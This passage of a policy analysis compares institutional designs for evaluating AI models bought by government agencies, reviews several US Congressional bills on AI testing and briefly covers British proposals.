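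| Scarce talent and cost | Good: experts test each model once, though every agency needs a few testers | Fair: agencies share one pool, but all want it after the same update | Fair: the experts already work there, but each lead agency needs its own testing team | Poor: the government has to find and pay two expert teams |
| Knowledge of use | Good: the agency tests with its own cases and staff | Good: borrowed testers work beside caseworkers, until they leave | Poor: weapons scientists don't know the benefits rules | Poor: two outside teams can both lack the agency's forms |
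| Independence | Fair: the centre has no stake in the purchase, but the buying office can influence the agency's half | Fair: testers have another job to return to, but work under the agency's managers | Fair: Energy isn't the buyer, but the NSA wants some of the models it tests | Good: officials can't easily bury a finding that another body also has |
| Classified work | Fair: agencies can test secret uses, but the centre needs cleared staff for the models | Fair: cleared testers can go to the data, but there may be few of them | Good: the lead agencies have the clearances, networks and secret knowledge | Fair: it works if the second team also has clearances |
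| One evaluator's mistake | Fair: agencies catch some local flaws but inherit most flaws in the model | Fair: agencies run separate tests, but the same visitors bring the same methods | Poor: each subject has one evaluator, and some flaws belong to no subject | Good: different methods should catch some of what the centre misses |

The last design would rate higher on knowledge of use if the agency itself were the second evaluator, but the agency's managers could suppress a finding more easily than managers at an outside body could.

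### What would the bills in Congress do?

Most of the bills are meant to stop dangerous models, so they would change who tests models much more than who tests how agencies use them. None had become law by early December 2026. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

| Proposal | Where evaluation would sit | Would it reach a model sold only to the government? | Status |
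|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, inside NIST | Yes, if the developer volunteers it | Approved by the House science committee in June |
| Great American AI Act | Private auditors licensed by CAISI, which would stay in the Commerce Department | Probably, if the developer is large enough | Discussion draft, partly turned into separate bills |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Apparently, because selling access counts as deployment | Referred to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
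| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers licensed by a new Commerce Department regulator | Probably, if the model is large enough | Introduced in the House in July, then revised |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers, under a new Commerce Department regulator | Unclear, because approval is tied to release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, under the Commerce Department | Probably, because it covers internal and external deployment | Draft text released on December 2 |

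The AI Security and Innovation Act would change the least. It would write CAISI into law and leave it in NIST (House Science Committee, 2026). CAISI's job would be to help outside organisations and federal agencies exchange information about AI risks. The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed housing CAISI in the Energy Department, partly because that department has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

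The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would assign testing directly to the Department of Energy. The department would have 90 days to set up a programme, and developers would have to take part or face fines of at least $1 million a day. They would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The programme would arrange third-party assessments and "blind" evaluations where feasible, so this bill comes closest to having a built-in second evaluator.

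But a developer would only have to take part in the programme, not get a good result, before selling its model. The department would send its formal report to the participants, but the bill would not require it to send the report to agencies that buy the model. The benefits agency could therefore buy a model that had done badly in a government test without learning of the result.

The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act both rely on private verifiers hired by developers. The Great American AI Act would let CAISI revoke a verifier's licence for using obsolete methods or failing to stay independent. It would also protect verifiers from claims for losses caused by models they had audited. Developers would have to hire a verifier but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the audits could put trade secrets at risk, according to the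 Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The draft's broad limits on state AI laws were a bigger obstacle. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet, but judged it harmful on balance because of those limits. *Congress moves at tech pace* reported that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier-oversight provisions as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Trahan has since revised that bill, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version.

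In the July version, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then have suspended the model. If the Secretary had provisionally suspended the model behind the claims tool, the benefits agency would have had to process claims without it for up to 45 days, even if the danger had nothing to do with benefits. Agencies would need a plan for such a suspension under any bill with emergency powers.

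Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. His interest in outside testers fits his earlier essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), which called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

The SAFE AI Act would put government employees in that role. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three newest proposals, partly because it is the only one in which the government does the testing itself. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Celeste Maloy, the bill's one Republican sponsor, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,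 2026). Evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to share its views, so the government would be wise to rotate them.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. A developer that updated its model every three months would release about six versions in that time.

None of the six proposals appears to require a test of the claims tool with the agency's own files and caseworkers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a tool that summarises medical letters may run on a smaller one. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill from Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, dealt with how agencies themselves buy, develop and use AI. The *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

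### British proposals

There seems to be no comparable British bill, and no proposal for a central service to evaluate the AI that departments buy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan to certify private testing firms resembles the American licensing schemes, except that the firms would test AI for particular sensitive uses. Such tests would be more useful to a benefits department than another test of the model alone. The Ada Lovelace Institute's plan for UK AISI to work with sector regulators is closer to having a lead agency for each subject.

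The central digital office's draft plan for running AI services comes closest to a central test of the model followed by a test in each agency. It would pause a service for retesting after its AI model changes. But it doesn't give UK AISI the job of testing the model first, so every department using that model might have to repeat the same general tests while its service was paused.
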